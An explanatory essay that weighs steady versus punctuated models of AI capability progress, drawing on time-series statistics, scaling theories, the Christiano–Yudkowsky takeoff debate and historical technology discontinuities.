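# Jumps, steady gains and plateaus in AI capability, and how far better engineering can replace new capability

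## What the two models of progress claim

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can now do much that those of five years ago could not, but people who study the field disagree about the pattern of that progress. Some hold that capability advances in short bursts separated by long periods of little change. Others hold that it improves at a regular rate, so extending the trend in past results gives a fair idea of the near future. Both camps accept that progress has been fast, but they disagree about what forecasters can infer from it. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) treats three courses up to 2030 as plausible: a slowdown or plateau, for instance because data or energy run short; continuation at current rates; and a dramatic acceleration, if AI systems begin to speed up AI research itself. A related question is whether AI could stop gaining capability and still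 become much more useful, because the engineering around it keeps improving.

### Level shifts, slope changes and the size of a jump

Suppose someone reads an index of AI capability every six months, in two imaginary worlds.

| Month | 0 | 6 | 12 | 18 | 24 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World A | 100 | 102 | 104 | 112 | 114 | 116 |
| World B | 100 | 102 | 104 | 108 | 112 | 116 |

In world A the index rises by 2 points each half-year, except for one half-year when it rises by 8. This is a level shift, a one-off jump after which progress continues at its old rate. In world B the half-yearly gain doubles from 2 points to 4 after month 12 and stays at 4. This is a slope change, a lasting rise or fall in the rate of progress. An observer with readings only from months 0, 12 and 30 would see 100, 104 and 116 in both worlds and could not tell them apart. But two years after the last reading,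 world A stands at 124 and world B at 132.

Statisticians handle both kinds of change with a single equation. Van Leeuwen, Lugtig and Feskens (2024), in *The performance of interrupted time series designs*, write it as

Y = β₀ + β₁T + β₂X + β₃TX + ε

where Y is the reading, T is the time since some event, X is 0 before the event and 1 after it, and ε is random error. The old rate of progress is β₁, the level shift is β₂ and the slope change is β₃. With the event at month 12 and time in half-years, world A has β₂ = 6 and β₃ = 0, while world B has β₂ = 0 and β₃ = 2.

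This requires at least two readings on each side of the event, and the rules of thumb that van Leeuwen and colleagues collected set the minimum at six, eight or twelve. In their simulations, the chance of detecting a level shift depended mostly on sample size, while the chance of detecting a slope change depended on the number of readings. Their worked example used Dutch schoolchildren's mathematics scores from before and after the pandemic closures. One cohort had more than 42,000 pupils but only three test dates after the first closure. The basic equation gave a slope change of −7.34, but the estimate became +24.78 when the researchers added a term to let learning slow down with age. Records of AI progress similarly contain many test results but few dates on which a new best system appeared. Testing each system on more tasks makes the individual readings more precise but does little to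 show whether the slope has changed.

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* measures jumps in years, so that jumps in different fields can be compared. The discontinuity size is the number of years of progress, at the earlier rate, that one advance delivered at once. It equals the gain divided by the earlier yearly rate, minus the years that actually passed. If a measure had been rising by 2 units a year and went from 600 to 800 in five years, the gain of 200 represents a hundred years of progress, and the discontinuity size is 95 years. World A's leap of 8 points, at an earlier rate of 4 a year, comes to a year and a half. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity substantial if it is at least ten years, which is a demanding standard for a field as young as AI. Its *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (AGI is artificial general intelligence)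 cites a 2007 jump in the strength of chess programs worth a bit over five years.

World B's fourth reading also counts as a small discontinuity, of half a year, because at month 18 nobody can know that the faster rate will last, and the researchers accept a new growth rate only at the third point. Because this method subtracts the time that passed, a century of standstill followed by all the expected progress at once has a discontinuity size of zero. A perfectly regular staircase would therefore contain no discontinuities. A low count is evidence against large surprises relative to trend, but much weaker evidence against progress by steps.

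### The AI terms

Most of the systems discussed here are language models. Developers train these programs on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and the trained models can answer questions, write software or summarise documents. Training compute is the amount of calculation used in training. It has grown exponentially since 2012, and according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the largest training runs probably passed 10²⁶ operations in 2025.

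Developers then continue with reinforcement learning, in which the model makes attempts at a task, a person or a program scores them, and training makes higher-scoring behaviour more likely. A reasoning model is a language model trained, largely in this way, to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released an early version of o1, the first prominent reasoning model, in September 2024. By late 2025, developers of all the major general-purpose models were using reinforcement learning to improve reasoning, according to *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, a Transformer article by the leaders of the safety report.

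A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. A percentage score cannot go above 100, so researchers have built measures with more room to rise. One is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score per model that the research group Epoch AI estimates from many benchmarks. Another is the time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%.

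A harness, which some engineers call a scaffold, is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory, instructions and checks. In the experiments in *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), one model was told to build a harness for another. It had to inspect sample cases, try out a design, analyse the failures and refine the design before a final run on the full benchmark. The second model stayed the same, so any gain came from the harness.

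### What "steady" means depends on the scale

In the steady model, capability improves at a regular rate on a suitable scale, so past trends predict the near future. The rate can be a constant amount each year (linear growth) or a constant percentage (exponential growth). The series 100, 200, 400, 800 appears to start slowly and then rise sharply on an ordinary chart, but it is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances represent equal ratios. Proponents of the steady model have to name the scale in advance, because almost any smooth rising curve becomes straight on some scale chosen afterwards.

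Some patterns are more sensitive to this choice than others. A slope change on one scale can disappear on another, as that series shows. A sudden jump remains a jump, though its size relative to other gains may change. A plateau, a period in which the best available capability barely improves on a stated measure, is harder to remove, because a perfectly flat line stays flat on any scale. But rescaling can reveal progress in a nearly flat line. For example, a rise in accuracy from 99% to 99.9% looks flat, even though the error rate has fallen tenfold.

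Slope changes also occur on logarithmic scales. In a recent case, *TasteVal* (2026) compared AI systems' judgement about research experiments with that of human experts. A single exponential trend fitted its main measure badly, with models in the middle of the period falling below the line and models at both ends above it. The researchers then tried every release date with at least three models on each side, fitted separate lines before and after it, and placed the break at the date that improved the fit most, in December 2025. Such a search always finds some best date, so the improvement must be larger to count as evidence of a real break than if the date had been chosen in advance.

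Even a steady trend may come from uneven advances in the underlying technologies. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) model capability as the product of several technologies, each following an S-curve in which growth is slow, then fast, then levels off. The percentage growth rate of the product is roughly proportional to the number of technologies that have not yet passed their midpoint. Capability therefore grows exponentially while new technologies replace exhausted ones at an even pace, and flattens when new ones stop arriving. Ge and colleagues think that language models' basic abilities were already levelling off when reasoning arrived and kept overall capability rising, but they concede that the data alone cannot rule out either continued exponential growth or an approaching plateau.

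### From fossils to factories

The rival view takes its name from palaeontology. In *Punctuated Equilibria* (1972), Eldredge and Gould rejected what they called phyletic gradualism, the idea that whole populations turn slowly and evenly into new species. If that were so, the fossil record should contain long chains of intermediate forms. It mostly does not, which palaeontologists since Darwin had blamed on missing rock. Eldredge and Gould argued instead that "many breaks in the fossil record are real", because new species arise rapidly in small populations cut off at the edge of the parent species' range, and change little afterwards. On their account, a new form appears abruptly in a column of rock because it evolved elsewhere and then migrated there.

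Their argument was as much about how to read evidence as about evolution. They observed that the gradualism in most supposed cases of gradual change consisted of dashed lines that researchers had drawn between known samples. They also admitted that their own picture was a preconception and that fossils could not decide between the two, so they based the case for punctuation on what biologists knew about living species. A chart of AI progress that joins one model release to the next raises the same worry. Brandeis University's *All you need to know about Punctuated Equilibrium (almost)* explains that "gradual" can refer to either the mode of change or its tempo. A burst in geological time may still consist of many small steps, one generation after another.

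Anderson and Tushman offered a version for industry in *Technological Discontinuities and Dominant Designs* (1990). In their cycle, a breakthrough sets off an "era of ferment" in which rival designs compete. One dominant design wins, and incremental improvement follows until the next breakthrough. They tested this on cement from 1888, glass from 1893 and minicomputers from 1958, all up to the early 1980s. Most of the technical progress came in the eras of ferment, which supports the punctuated view. However, the breakthrough never became the dominant design, and the design that did lagged behind the best performance available, so the most widely used version of a technology was not the most capable one. Sales peaked only after the dominant design had emerged.

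*Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (M'Hamdi and Jeong, 2026) defines punctuated equilibrium as fairly persistent levels of performance interrupted by concentrated advances. The paper adds that the long-run growth rate is the same whether a given total gain comes from many small advances or one large one. Applied to AI, the punctuated model is the view that capability advances in short bursts separated by long periods of little change.

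Baciak, Cellucci and Falkowski (2026), in *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence*, defend it outright. They divide the history of AI since 1943 into five eras separated by sudden transitions, the latest in 2017 with the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Their quantitative evidence is that growth in the ECI nearly doubled in April 2024, from about 8 to about 15 points a year. This does not support their conclusion, because the ECI was already rising before April 2024 and then rose faster without levelling off, which is a slope change, as in world B. Their formal definition of a transition also concerns which systems people deploy, and one of their main examples is ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. Use can change abruptly while the technology improves by small steps. M'Hamdi and Jeong point to an older economic model in which this happens because people resist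 switching.

### Capability and engineering maturity

Underlying capability is what a trained model can do at least sometimes, given good conditions. Engineering maturity is how reliably, cheaply and conveniently existing capability is turned into finished work. For example, a language model that checks a supplier's invoices against a company's orders might find every mismatch in six out of ten attempts when given the right files and a clear instruction. An engineer then writes a harness that fetches the files, runs the check three times, compares the totals with the ledger and sends any disagreement to a clerk. Now 98 out of 100 batches come out right. The harness has raised engineering maturity but not underlying capability, since the model could already do the check.

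Suppose the company also wants to detect a fraud spread across several years of accounts, and the model fails every time. More reliable file-fetching will not help. The company must wait for a better model, unless the engineer can break the task into steps that the current one can manage. Because such workarounds are possible, the boundary between engineering and capability is less clear than the definitions suggest, and a benchmark score usually reflects both the model and its harness.

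*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes the trend in capability as "steady rather than sudden". If that trend stopped, it argues, output would probably keep growing for a while, because the price of a fixed capability has fallen every year and running the same model with more computation produces more. Leicht (2024), in *Future AI Progress Might Not Be Linear. Policymakers Should Be Prepared*, is more worried about how a plateau would end. It might come from technical limits or from investors losing patience, but computing power would keep getting cheaper and adoption would keep spreading, so whatever ended the plateau could take effect very fast. Neither argument establishes how much engineering can deliver. The cleanest evidence would come from following one unchanged model for years. The stronger a substitute engineering is for new capability, the longer the results people get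 from that model should keep improving after its release.

### What each model predicts

Versions of both models have had committed defenders for years. Notably, the AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky have disagreed over them, with Christiano arguing for smooth progress and Yudkowsky for jumps. Either model can fit almost any record of progress if it is stated loosely, so it helps to specify what each one rules out.

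If the steady model is right, then measuring capability twice as often, on a scale chosen beforehand, should show gains about half as large between measurements. Forecasts that extend the trend should miss by modest amounts and in no consistent direction. The model is compatible with an occasional change in slope, provided that the new trend then holds, but not with a change every year, because the trend would then be useless for prediction.

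The punctuated model implies that most of the total gain in capability comes in a few short bursts, separated by long plateaus in which the best system barely improves. If the model is right, measuring capability more often should make this concentration clearer. Trend forecasts should be too high during plateaus and too low across bursts.

In World A, for example, half of the 16-point gain falls between months 12 and 18. Monthly readings might show a gain of more than 6 points in one month and almost nothing unusual in the other five, which would favour the punctuated model. Or they might show six gains of about 1.3 points each, which would be a brief period of faster but smooth growth. Shorter intervals help only up to a point, however. The best available model improves only when a developer releases a new one, so daily readings would show flat stretches separated by jumps under either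 model of progress. The interval therefore has to be longer than the usual gap between releases, and the question becomes whether a handful of releases account for most of several years' progress.

A rise in the rate of progress is harder to assign to one model. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models. This could be a steady trend that changed slope once, or the start of a burst. Deciding between the two requires knowing whether a plateau came before the acceleration, and whether growth afterwards fell back towards zero or held at the new rate.

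## Theories of why progress would be jumpy or smooth

Researchers make discoveries at particular moments, and most techniques improve quickly for a while and then level off. Overall capability can rise steadily or in steps, depending on how many of these advances overlap, how much each one adds, and whether any of them makes the others far more valuable. People who agree about how invention works can still draw opposite conclusions about AI, mostly because they disagree about the last of these factors.

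### Overlapping S-curves

Suppose each new technique eventually adds 10 points to an index of capability, following an S-curve that takes 4.4 years to climb from 1 point to 9. In year t it contributes 10/(1 + e^(c − t)) points, where c is the year when it reaches half its full contribution. Identical techniques arrive at regular intervals, and the index is the sum of their contributions. Only the interval differs between the rows of this table.

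| Years between techniques | Fastest pace (points a year) | Slowest pace (points a year) | Fastest divided by slowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.01 | 4.99 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 2.86 | 2.15 | 1.3 |
| 6 | 2.55 | 0.91 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 2.50 | 0.13 | 19 |

If a new technique arrives every two years, the index is practically a straight line, but if one arrives every ten years, it is a staircase that rises 19 times as fast in its steep parts as in its flat ones. Staircases therefore appear only when the gaps between techniques are much longer than the time a technique takes to mature. Such gaps should be rare when many people in a field are working on different ideas.

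Real techniques also differ in size. If one technique in the two-year series were worth 50 points instead of 10, the pace would rise from 5 points a year to a peak of 15, then fall back. So the total grows smoothly only if advances are frequent and broadly similar in size. Ge and colleagues multiply their S-curves instead of adding them, but their smooth growth also depends on a regular supply of new technologies.

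If that supply stopped, a trend that had held for decades would fade within about four years, giving forecasters little notice. The index is still rising by 4.8 points a year two years before the last technique in the two-year series reaches its halfway mark, but by only 1.3 points a year two years after that mark.

### Skills that a network learns whole

Progress in language models may involve many thousands of overlapping advances. Developers track training with the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. Many studies have found that average loss falls as a power law in the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. Each doubling in size removes about the same fraction of the loss that a larger model could still remove. Yet particular abilities sometimes seem to appear abruptly. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu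 and colleagues, 2023) proposes a way for both to be true.

They assume that prediction depends on a long list of separate facts and skills, which they call quanta, and that a network has either learned a given quantum or has not. Some quanta help with more predictions than others, so a well-trained network learns them in order of usefulness. Finally, they assume that usefulness itself follows a power law. The k-th skill on the list helps with a randomly chosen prediction with probability

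p(k) ∝ k^−(α+1)

where α is a positive constant. A network that has learned the first n skills still makes avoidable errors on every prediction that needs a later one. Adding up the probabilities of all those later skills gives an avoidable loss proportional to n^−α. If each skill takes up the same number of parameters, a network twice as large learns twice as many skills, and the loss falls as a power law in size.

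The steps are hard to see in the total because nearly all of them are tiny. Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent α of about 0.083 in real language models, which means that doubling a model's size removes between 5% and 6% of the avoidable loss. With that exponent, the most common skill would help with about 8% of predictions, the hundredth with about 0.05% and the ten-thousandth with about 0.0004%. When a network acquired the ten-thousandth skill, the change would be obvious to someone who needed that skill but too small to notice in the average.

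To check that the mechanism could work, they trained small networks on an artificial problem. Each network received a string of 100 binary digits and had to compute whether the sum of three particular digits was odd or even. The problem had 500 versions, each with its own three digits, and some versions came up far more often than others. The loss on any one version stayed flat and then dropped, but the drops came at different times, and the average over all 500 fell smoothly.

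Real language models fit the theory less neatly. Michaud and colleagues tested Pythia, a family of openly released models with between 19 million and 6.4 billion parameters (not counting those that encode the vocabulary), on about 10 million pieces of text. On some pieces the loss dropped at one particular model size, but more typically it improved at several sizes. They suggest this is because most predictions draw on several skills. This explanation makes the theory hard to refute, because any smooth curve could be the sum of many small hidden steps. They concede that a smooth underlying process might be a simpler explanation, and that their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete. They also tried to find the skills directly by grouping 10,000 of the smallest model's predictions according to which parameters mattered for each. Group sizes fell off with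 a slope of about −1.24, compared with the −1.08 the theory implied. Since they put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, the result is compatible with the theory but does little to confirm it.

*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the quantization model usually underestimates how quickly loss falls during training. The paper's alternative, the Domino model, gives the same exponent for training time as for model size, which is closer to published results, although it also fails in some cases. The networks in *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) gradually built up useful internal features while their answers remained poor, and then suddenly mastered the whole task. A single training run could therefore show gradual change inside a network, a jump in its score on one task and a smooth curve in its average score over many tasks.

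Under the quantization model, then, broad averages should improve steadily, while performance on narrow tasks can jump, particularly when AI systems learn the skills a task needs in close succession. The theory relates loss to model size and training, so it predicts nothing about dates unless developers also increase these at a regular rate. It also treats skills as independent, though Michaud and colleagues suggest that a hierarchy, in which some skills depend on others, might be more realistic. If one missing skill were holding back thousands of others, learning it could make even a broad average jump.

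### Waiting for the next record

The most extensive evidence for a general law of jumpy progress comes from *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (Yin and Wang, 2026). It covers over 6.8 million attempts at about 6,700 tasks in nine fields, and records each attempt that beat all earlier ones at the same task. The last column below is the average number of attempts per task.

| Field | Tasks | Attempts | Attempts per task |
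|---|---|---|---|
| Superconducting materials | 33 | 38,576 | 1,169 |
| Protein structures | 3,644 | 143,343 | 39 |
| Artificial intelligence | 385 | 10,439 | 27 |
| Biomedical computing challenges | 70 | 15,529 | 222 |
| Data science contests (Kaggle) | 2,067 | 5,792,702 | 2,802 |
| Data science contests (TopCoder) | 414 | 188,807 | 456 |
| Contests on hard computing problems | 19 | 45,914 | 2,417 |
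| Formula 1 racing | 41 | 589,081 | 14,368 |
| Wheel-building experiments | 56 | 1,400 | 25 |

Three regularities held in every field. Most attempts fell within a few very long waits between records, while many records came in quick succession. The number of records grew more slowly than the number of attempts but faster than its logarithm. The waits were also correlated, so the longer a task had gone without a record, the longer the next record tended to take. Fast starts led to more records than slow starts did, so record counts for tasks in the same field diverged widely. Recent history predicted the next few attempts well but the long run poorly.

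Simple theories of search do not produce this combination. If every attempt were an independent draw from the same pool of possible solutions, the number of records after n attempts would grow only as ln n, because each record is harder to beat than the last. If each attempt instead had the same fixed probability of improving on the best so far, the number of records would grow in proportion to n, and a long wait for one record would not help predict the wait for the next.

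Yin and Wang's model treats a solution as a bundle of many components, each with a score. With a fixed probability, an inventor makes a radical reset and draws new random scores for every component. Otherwise, the inventor takes the best existing solution and redraws one component until its score beats the old one. This sets a record, and the inventor moves to the next component. Components that have had few tries are easy to improve, so records come quickly. A component that already has a very good score can take hundreds of attempts to improve. If the last Q attempts have all failed, and radical resets are too rare to matter, the chance that the next w will also fail is roughly Q/(Q + w). After 10 failures, there is about an even chance that the next 10 attempts will fail too, and after 1,000 failures, the same is true of the next 1,000.

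In this model the number of records in n attempts grows as n/ln n. Ignoring constant factors, that is about 145 records in the first 1,000 attempts and about 72,000 in the first million. Independent draws would give about 7 and 14. The chance that the next attempt sets a record falls slowly, from roughly one in 7 after 1,000 attempts to one in 14 after a million.

Two further predictions of the model also matched the data. Some of the programming contests hid entrants' solutions for the first two days and then published them. The open phases produced about 2.3 times as many records as closed phases of the same length. In closed data science contests, the current record holders kept setting records at a nearly constant rate, while everyone else's rate fell roughly in proportion to 1/n. Yin and Wang expect the same of AI companies that keep their best models private, because the leader can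 refine its own model but its rivals must leap past one they cannot see.

These results show that the chance of success in research is not constant, so a long wait is not necessarily bad luck. They support the punctuated model less strongly than the title suggests, for two main reasons.

First, Yin and Wang measure time in attempts rather than years, so progress with long plateaus in attempts can still accelerate from year to year. A wait of 100 attempts lasts a year in a field with 100 attempts a year, and about five weeks in a field with 1,000. Suppose the cumulative number of attempts doubles every year, from 1,000 to 2,000 to 4,000. The formula then gives 118 new records in one year and 219 in the next, although each attempt has become less likely to succeed.

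Second, a line that tracks the best result so far always moves in steps, because it changes only when a record is broken. Daily readings of the best available AI model would move the same way. Counting records also treats a gain of a hundredth of a point the same as a gain of ten points, so the count doesn't show whether a few bursts made up most of the total gain.

The theory's main predictions do not depend on how often inventors make radical resets, and hold even if they never make any. Finding the predicted pattern in a field is therefore not evidence that breakthroughs drive its progress. The formulas also describe what happens after very many attempts, while the average AI task in the data had 27 attempts, all of them algorithms that researchers chose to report.

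### Dividing history into eras

Yin and Wang measured performance, whereas Baciak and colleagues use a timeline to support a similar claim about the whole history of AI. Their first era ends with the 1956 Dartmouth Conference, where researchers founded the field. The second ends with the collapse of the market for expert systems, programs built from hand-written rules, which they date to 1986. The third ends in 2012, when AlexNet, an image-recognition network, won the ImageNet contest, and the fourth ends with the transformer in 2017. They also treat January 2025 as a turning point within the current era, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap reasoning model and a sell-off by investors cut market values by $589 billion.

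A conference, a commercial failure, a contest result, a neural network design and a fall in share prices can't be measured on a common scale, so nobody can use these events to compare the sizes of the transitions or to check that capability barely improved between them. Baciak and colleagues themselves call the timeline "descriptive".

Baciak and colleagues do offer a formal test, based on entropy, a number that is low when one AI system has nearly all the use and high when use is spread evenly over many. A transition occurs when entropy rises faster than some critical rate. Ten systems with equal shares have an entropy of 2.30. Suppose a vastly better system then replaces one of them and takes 91% of use, leaving its nine rivals with 1% each. Entropy falls to 0.50, so the test detects no transition even though capability has jumped. They leave the full calibration of their framework to future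 work and use it to organise and interpret events. The eras are therefore labels that they attached to known events afterwards. These labels may be useful to a historian, but they do not measure capability and cannot show that it advanced in bursts.

### Many small gains or one missing ingredient

Christiano and Yudkowsky have argued mainly about what the arrival of very powerful AI would look like, but their reasons apply to progress in general. Their dispute continues one from 2008, when Yudkowsky debated the economist Robin Hanson. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Hanson expected a gradual transformation like the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution, with each technology building on the one before.

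Christiano argues that competition makes progress smoother. When something is plainly valuable, many groups work on it and find the easy improvements early, so before anyone builds an extremely capable system, someone will have built a slightly worse one and profited from it. If a developer can raise a given sum for an AI that could take over the world, half that sum would probably have bought a merely transformative AI six months earlier, and investors would have funded it. New approaches also tend to start out worse than established ones, so outsiders can usually see a new approach catching up and estimate when it will overtake.

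In 2018 Christiano used this to predict that the world economy will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. The growth he forecast is continuous but very fast. If AI doubles the speed of AI research, the next doubling might take six months and the one after that three months.

Yudkowsky replied in 2021 that a small difference in design can produce an enormous difference in results. The clearest example is a nuclear reactor, where the multiplication factor is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces. Over 10,000 generations, a population of a million neutrons falls to about 45 if the factor is 0.999 and grows to about 22 billion if it is 1.001. The physics is continuous, but a 0.2% change in the factor determines whether the reaction dies out or runs away. Yudkowsky thinks that AI able to improve itself could cross a similar threshold.

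The other main example is human evolution. Chimpanzees have most of the brain machinery that humans have, but far less than a tenth of the human effect on the world. Yudkowsky takes this as evidence that some fairly small addition makes a mind far more general, and that AI developers might stumble on it. Markets would not necessarily reward the stages before it. For example, nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with 95% of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions.

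Christiano answers that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for their ability to build technology, whereas companies select AI systems for usefulness at every stage. A trait that leaps when nobody is optimising it can still improve gradually once thousands of people are. Yudkowsky accepts that the processes differ but thinks the leap would remain, because he takes human evolution to show that such a step exists in the space of possible minds, regardless of how that space is searched. This seems to be the central disagreement. Christiano's argument is strong for improvements that developers can see and pay for, but weaker for a component whose value nobody can recognise until most of the others are in place.

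Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagree about what counts as a precedent. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's best Go players, was far ahead of earlier Go programs, and Yudkowsky cites it as a break in the trend. Christiano counts it as a few years' progress at once, and thinks it happened because a large laboratory entered a field in which individual programmers had been setting the records. On that view, such jumps should become rarer as investment grows, because fewer neglected problems will be left for well-funded newcomers.

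Christiano's position is easier to test than Yudkowsky's. When they discussed Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing software, Christiano expected its commercial value to start small and then perhaps double every year. Yudkowsky would not have been surprised by either five years of stagnation or a massive leap within two. Steady growth is therefore some evidence for Christiano but only weak evidence against Yudkowsky, since the threshold might still lie ahead. Christiano has not ruled out a fast takeoff, meaning an abrupt transition to overwhelmingly powerful AI. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* puts his estimate of its probability at about one in three.

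### Continuity relative to inputs

Google DeepMind has based part of its safety plan on a version of the smooth view. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) assumes "approximate continuity", meaning that general capability will improve fairly smoothly and predictably as computing power, data and research effort increase. It does not assume that progress will be smooth over calendar time. If AI systems begin to do AI research, research effort could multiply within months, and capability with it, without contradicting the assumption.

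Jumps can occur under this assumption, but a model should not go from complete failure at a task to reliable success in one step. Surprises should also be rare enough to deal with individually, and should not affect many abilities at once. Within these limits, safety researchers can test their methods on each generation of models before the next arrives.

One statistical argument for smooth progress is that general capability depends on progress in many separate problems, so a single discovery should rarely change it much. If progress on one problem can substitute for progress on another, overall progress is a sum, and independent surprises tend to average out. With 100 equal, independent streams of research, each with a yearly gain that typically varies by as much as its own average, the total gain would vary by only about a tenth of its average. If the problems are complements, so that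 a system needs all of them solved, a breakthrough in one achieves little until the others are solved too.

Shah and colleagues also report that existing models' average performance over many tasks has been fairly predictable from the amount of computation. In one study, researchers predicted a model's average over 17 tasks to within a percentage point, using a twentieth of that model's computation. Individual tasks have been less predictable, but when Shah and colleagues searched the literature on sudden abilities, they found only a few cases in which a model went from chance to over 90% accuracy in one step. The two cases they describe both involved increasing training compute about tenfold or more.

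Shah and colleagues regard threshold effects as the best argument against their view that progress will be smooth. For example, many new abilities might become possible together once a model's reasoning reaches a certain level of coherence. Something similar has happened on a small scale with chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before answering. On many tasks, this helps only models above a certain size. Shah and colleagues point out that this size is only where chain-of-thought overtakes direct answering, and that average scores with the method rise smoothly as models grow. They expect threshold effects in AI to be minimal because other technologies have thresholds too, yet rarely show large discontinuities.

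The strongest reply starts from their own point about complements. If a job has ten steps that must all succeed, and a system completes nine of them 99% of the time but the tenth only 10% of the time, it finishes about 9% of jobs. Years of work on the other nine steps would barely change that figure. Once the tenth step also reaches 99%, the system finishes 90% of jobs, because the earlier improvements are no longer held back by the weak step. If many kinds of work share that weak step, they all improve at once. The weak step acts as Yudkowsky's missing ingredient, but this version of his argument doesn't require a mysterious core of intelligence.

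For this to cause a jump, the weak step has to improve suddenly. Developers who can see a bottleneck will concentrate on it, and if they raise its success rate from 10% to 30% to 60% over several models, the total also rises gradually. The reply is therefore most convincing for weaknesses that nobody has identified, or that a single change in method could remove. Shah and colleagues do not rule out that a radically different training method could bring a discontinuity. They also warn that most studies of sudden abilities vary the size of the model and keep the harness fixed, so improvements in the harness might produce larger jumps than those studies suggest. If outsiders discovered such an improvement, models already in public use could suddenly gain new abilities.

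Measuring continuity against inputs also has a drawback. If research effort grew a hundredfold in a year, capability could jump within that year without violating the assumption, yet governments and most companies would still have only that year to respond. Shah and colleagues answer that AI would have to speed up safety research as well, but this is a plan not yet supported by evidence. They have no theory that rules out a jump relative to inputs, and their confidence that one is unlikely rests partly on AI Impacts' historical survey, which found that large discontinuities were rare. The survey is good evidence about AI only if AI resembles the technologies it covered.

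## What the history of other technologies shows

The historical survey that Shah and colleagues rely on comes from AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI might develop. Its researchers looked for technologies that had jumped far ahead of their previous trends and found few clear cases. Researchers who followed ordinary commercial products more closely, from light bulbs to memory chips, found progress that looks more like a series of steps, which need not conflict with the AI Impacts finding.

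### One jump, measured in years

AI Impacts measured sudden jumps in technology by how many years ahead of the earlier trend they were. For Atlantic crossings, it tracked the average speed of the fastest crossing by anything that could have carried a live passenger. The best ships averaged 10.98 knots in 1841 and 26.06 knots in 1909, a rise of 0.221 knots a year. In 1919 John Alcock and Arthur Brown made the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in a modified bomber, at 106 knots. At the earlier rate, that gain of 80 knots would have taken 361 years. It came ten years after the previous record, so AI Impacts put the size of the discontinuity at 351 years.

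This calculation assumes that ships had been gaining a constant number of knots each year. A constant percentage gain fits the records of 1841 and 1909 just as well, and would put the flight only about 100 years ahead of the trend. The jump is huge either way, but the first assumption makes it more than three times as large.

Aircraft had improved gradually before they broke the transatlantic speed record. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, notes that the Wright brothers' first aeroplane could fly at about 30 miles an hour in 1903, roughly the speed of the best ocean liners. If it had been able to cross the Atlantic, it would have been about six years ahead of the trend, but it could fly only a few hundred feet of the roughly 1,600 miles required. Aircraft speed and range both improved for 16 years without affecting the record. When aircraft could finally fly far enough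 to cross, all the accumulated gains in speed showed up in the record at once.

Intercontinental missiles repeated the pattern in 1957. An unpowered projectile has to travel at about 7,000 knots to cross the ocean, so the first missile to manage it was bound to break the aircraft speed record by a wide margin. Grace thinks that someone watching rockets improve could have predicted this. Both cases are threshold effects, and they suggest tracking the components as well as the headline measure.

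### Jumps in 38 trends

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) covers 38 trends in about 21 areas. Twenty of the trends contained at least one jump worth more than ten years of progress, and 15 contained one worth more than a hundred. Many of the trends were short, noisy or full of gaps, so a new record could easily fall far from a line through the earlier ones. Grace therefore judged which jumps were clear breaks from an established trend, and called those "robust". Ten events produced robust jumps worth more than a hundred years of progress.

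| Event | Measure | Discontinuity size (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Tallest structure | Over 1,000 |
| *Great Eastern* steamship, 1858 | Ship size | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph cable, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Greatest altitude reached | 227 |
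| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of passengers across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | 132 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive energy for a given weight | About 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Warmest superconductor | 140 |

Robust jumps of this size occurred in 12 of the 38 trends, or 32%. They accounted for 14% of total progress in the average trend, and for 38% in the trends that had at least one. So even in this sample, most progress happened outside these jumps, though some of it may have come from smaller or less certain ones.

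The sample also favours jumps. AI Impacts gathered around ninety suggestions of technologies that might have advanced abruptly, partly by offering a bounty and by searching the web for pictures of abrupt graphs. The researchers then looked for data near each suspected jump. AI Impacts therefore treats its figures as a loose upper bound on how often similar trends jump. However, the researchers could also have missed some jumps, because the data for some trends cover a limited period.

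Nuño Sempere, who had earlier studied ship sizes for the same project, tried to correct for this by taking 50 technologies from Wikipedia's history of technology, which nobody had compiled with jumps in mind. Sempere read about each one and judged whether its progress had been discontinuous. Nineteen seemed to have had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably had not. Sempere called 12 of the discontinuities "big" (24% of the list) and guessed that a third of those would pass AI Impacts' stricter test. That would be 4 of the 50, or 8%, compared with AI Impacts' 32%.

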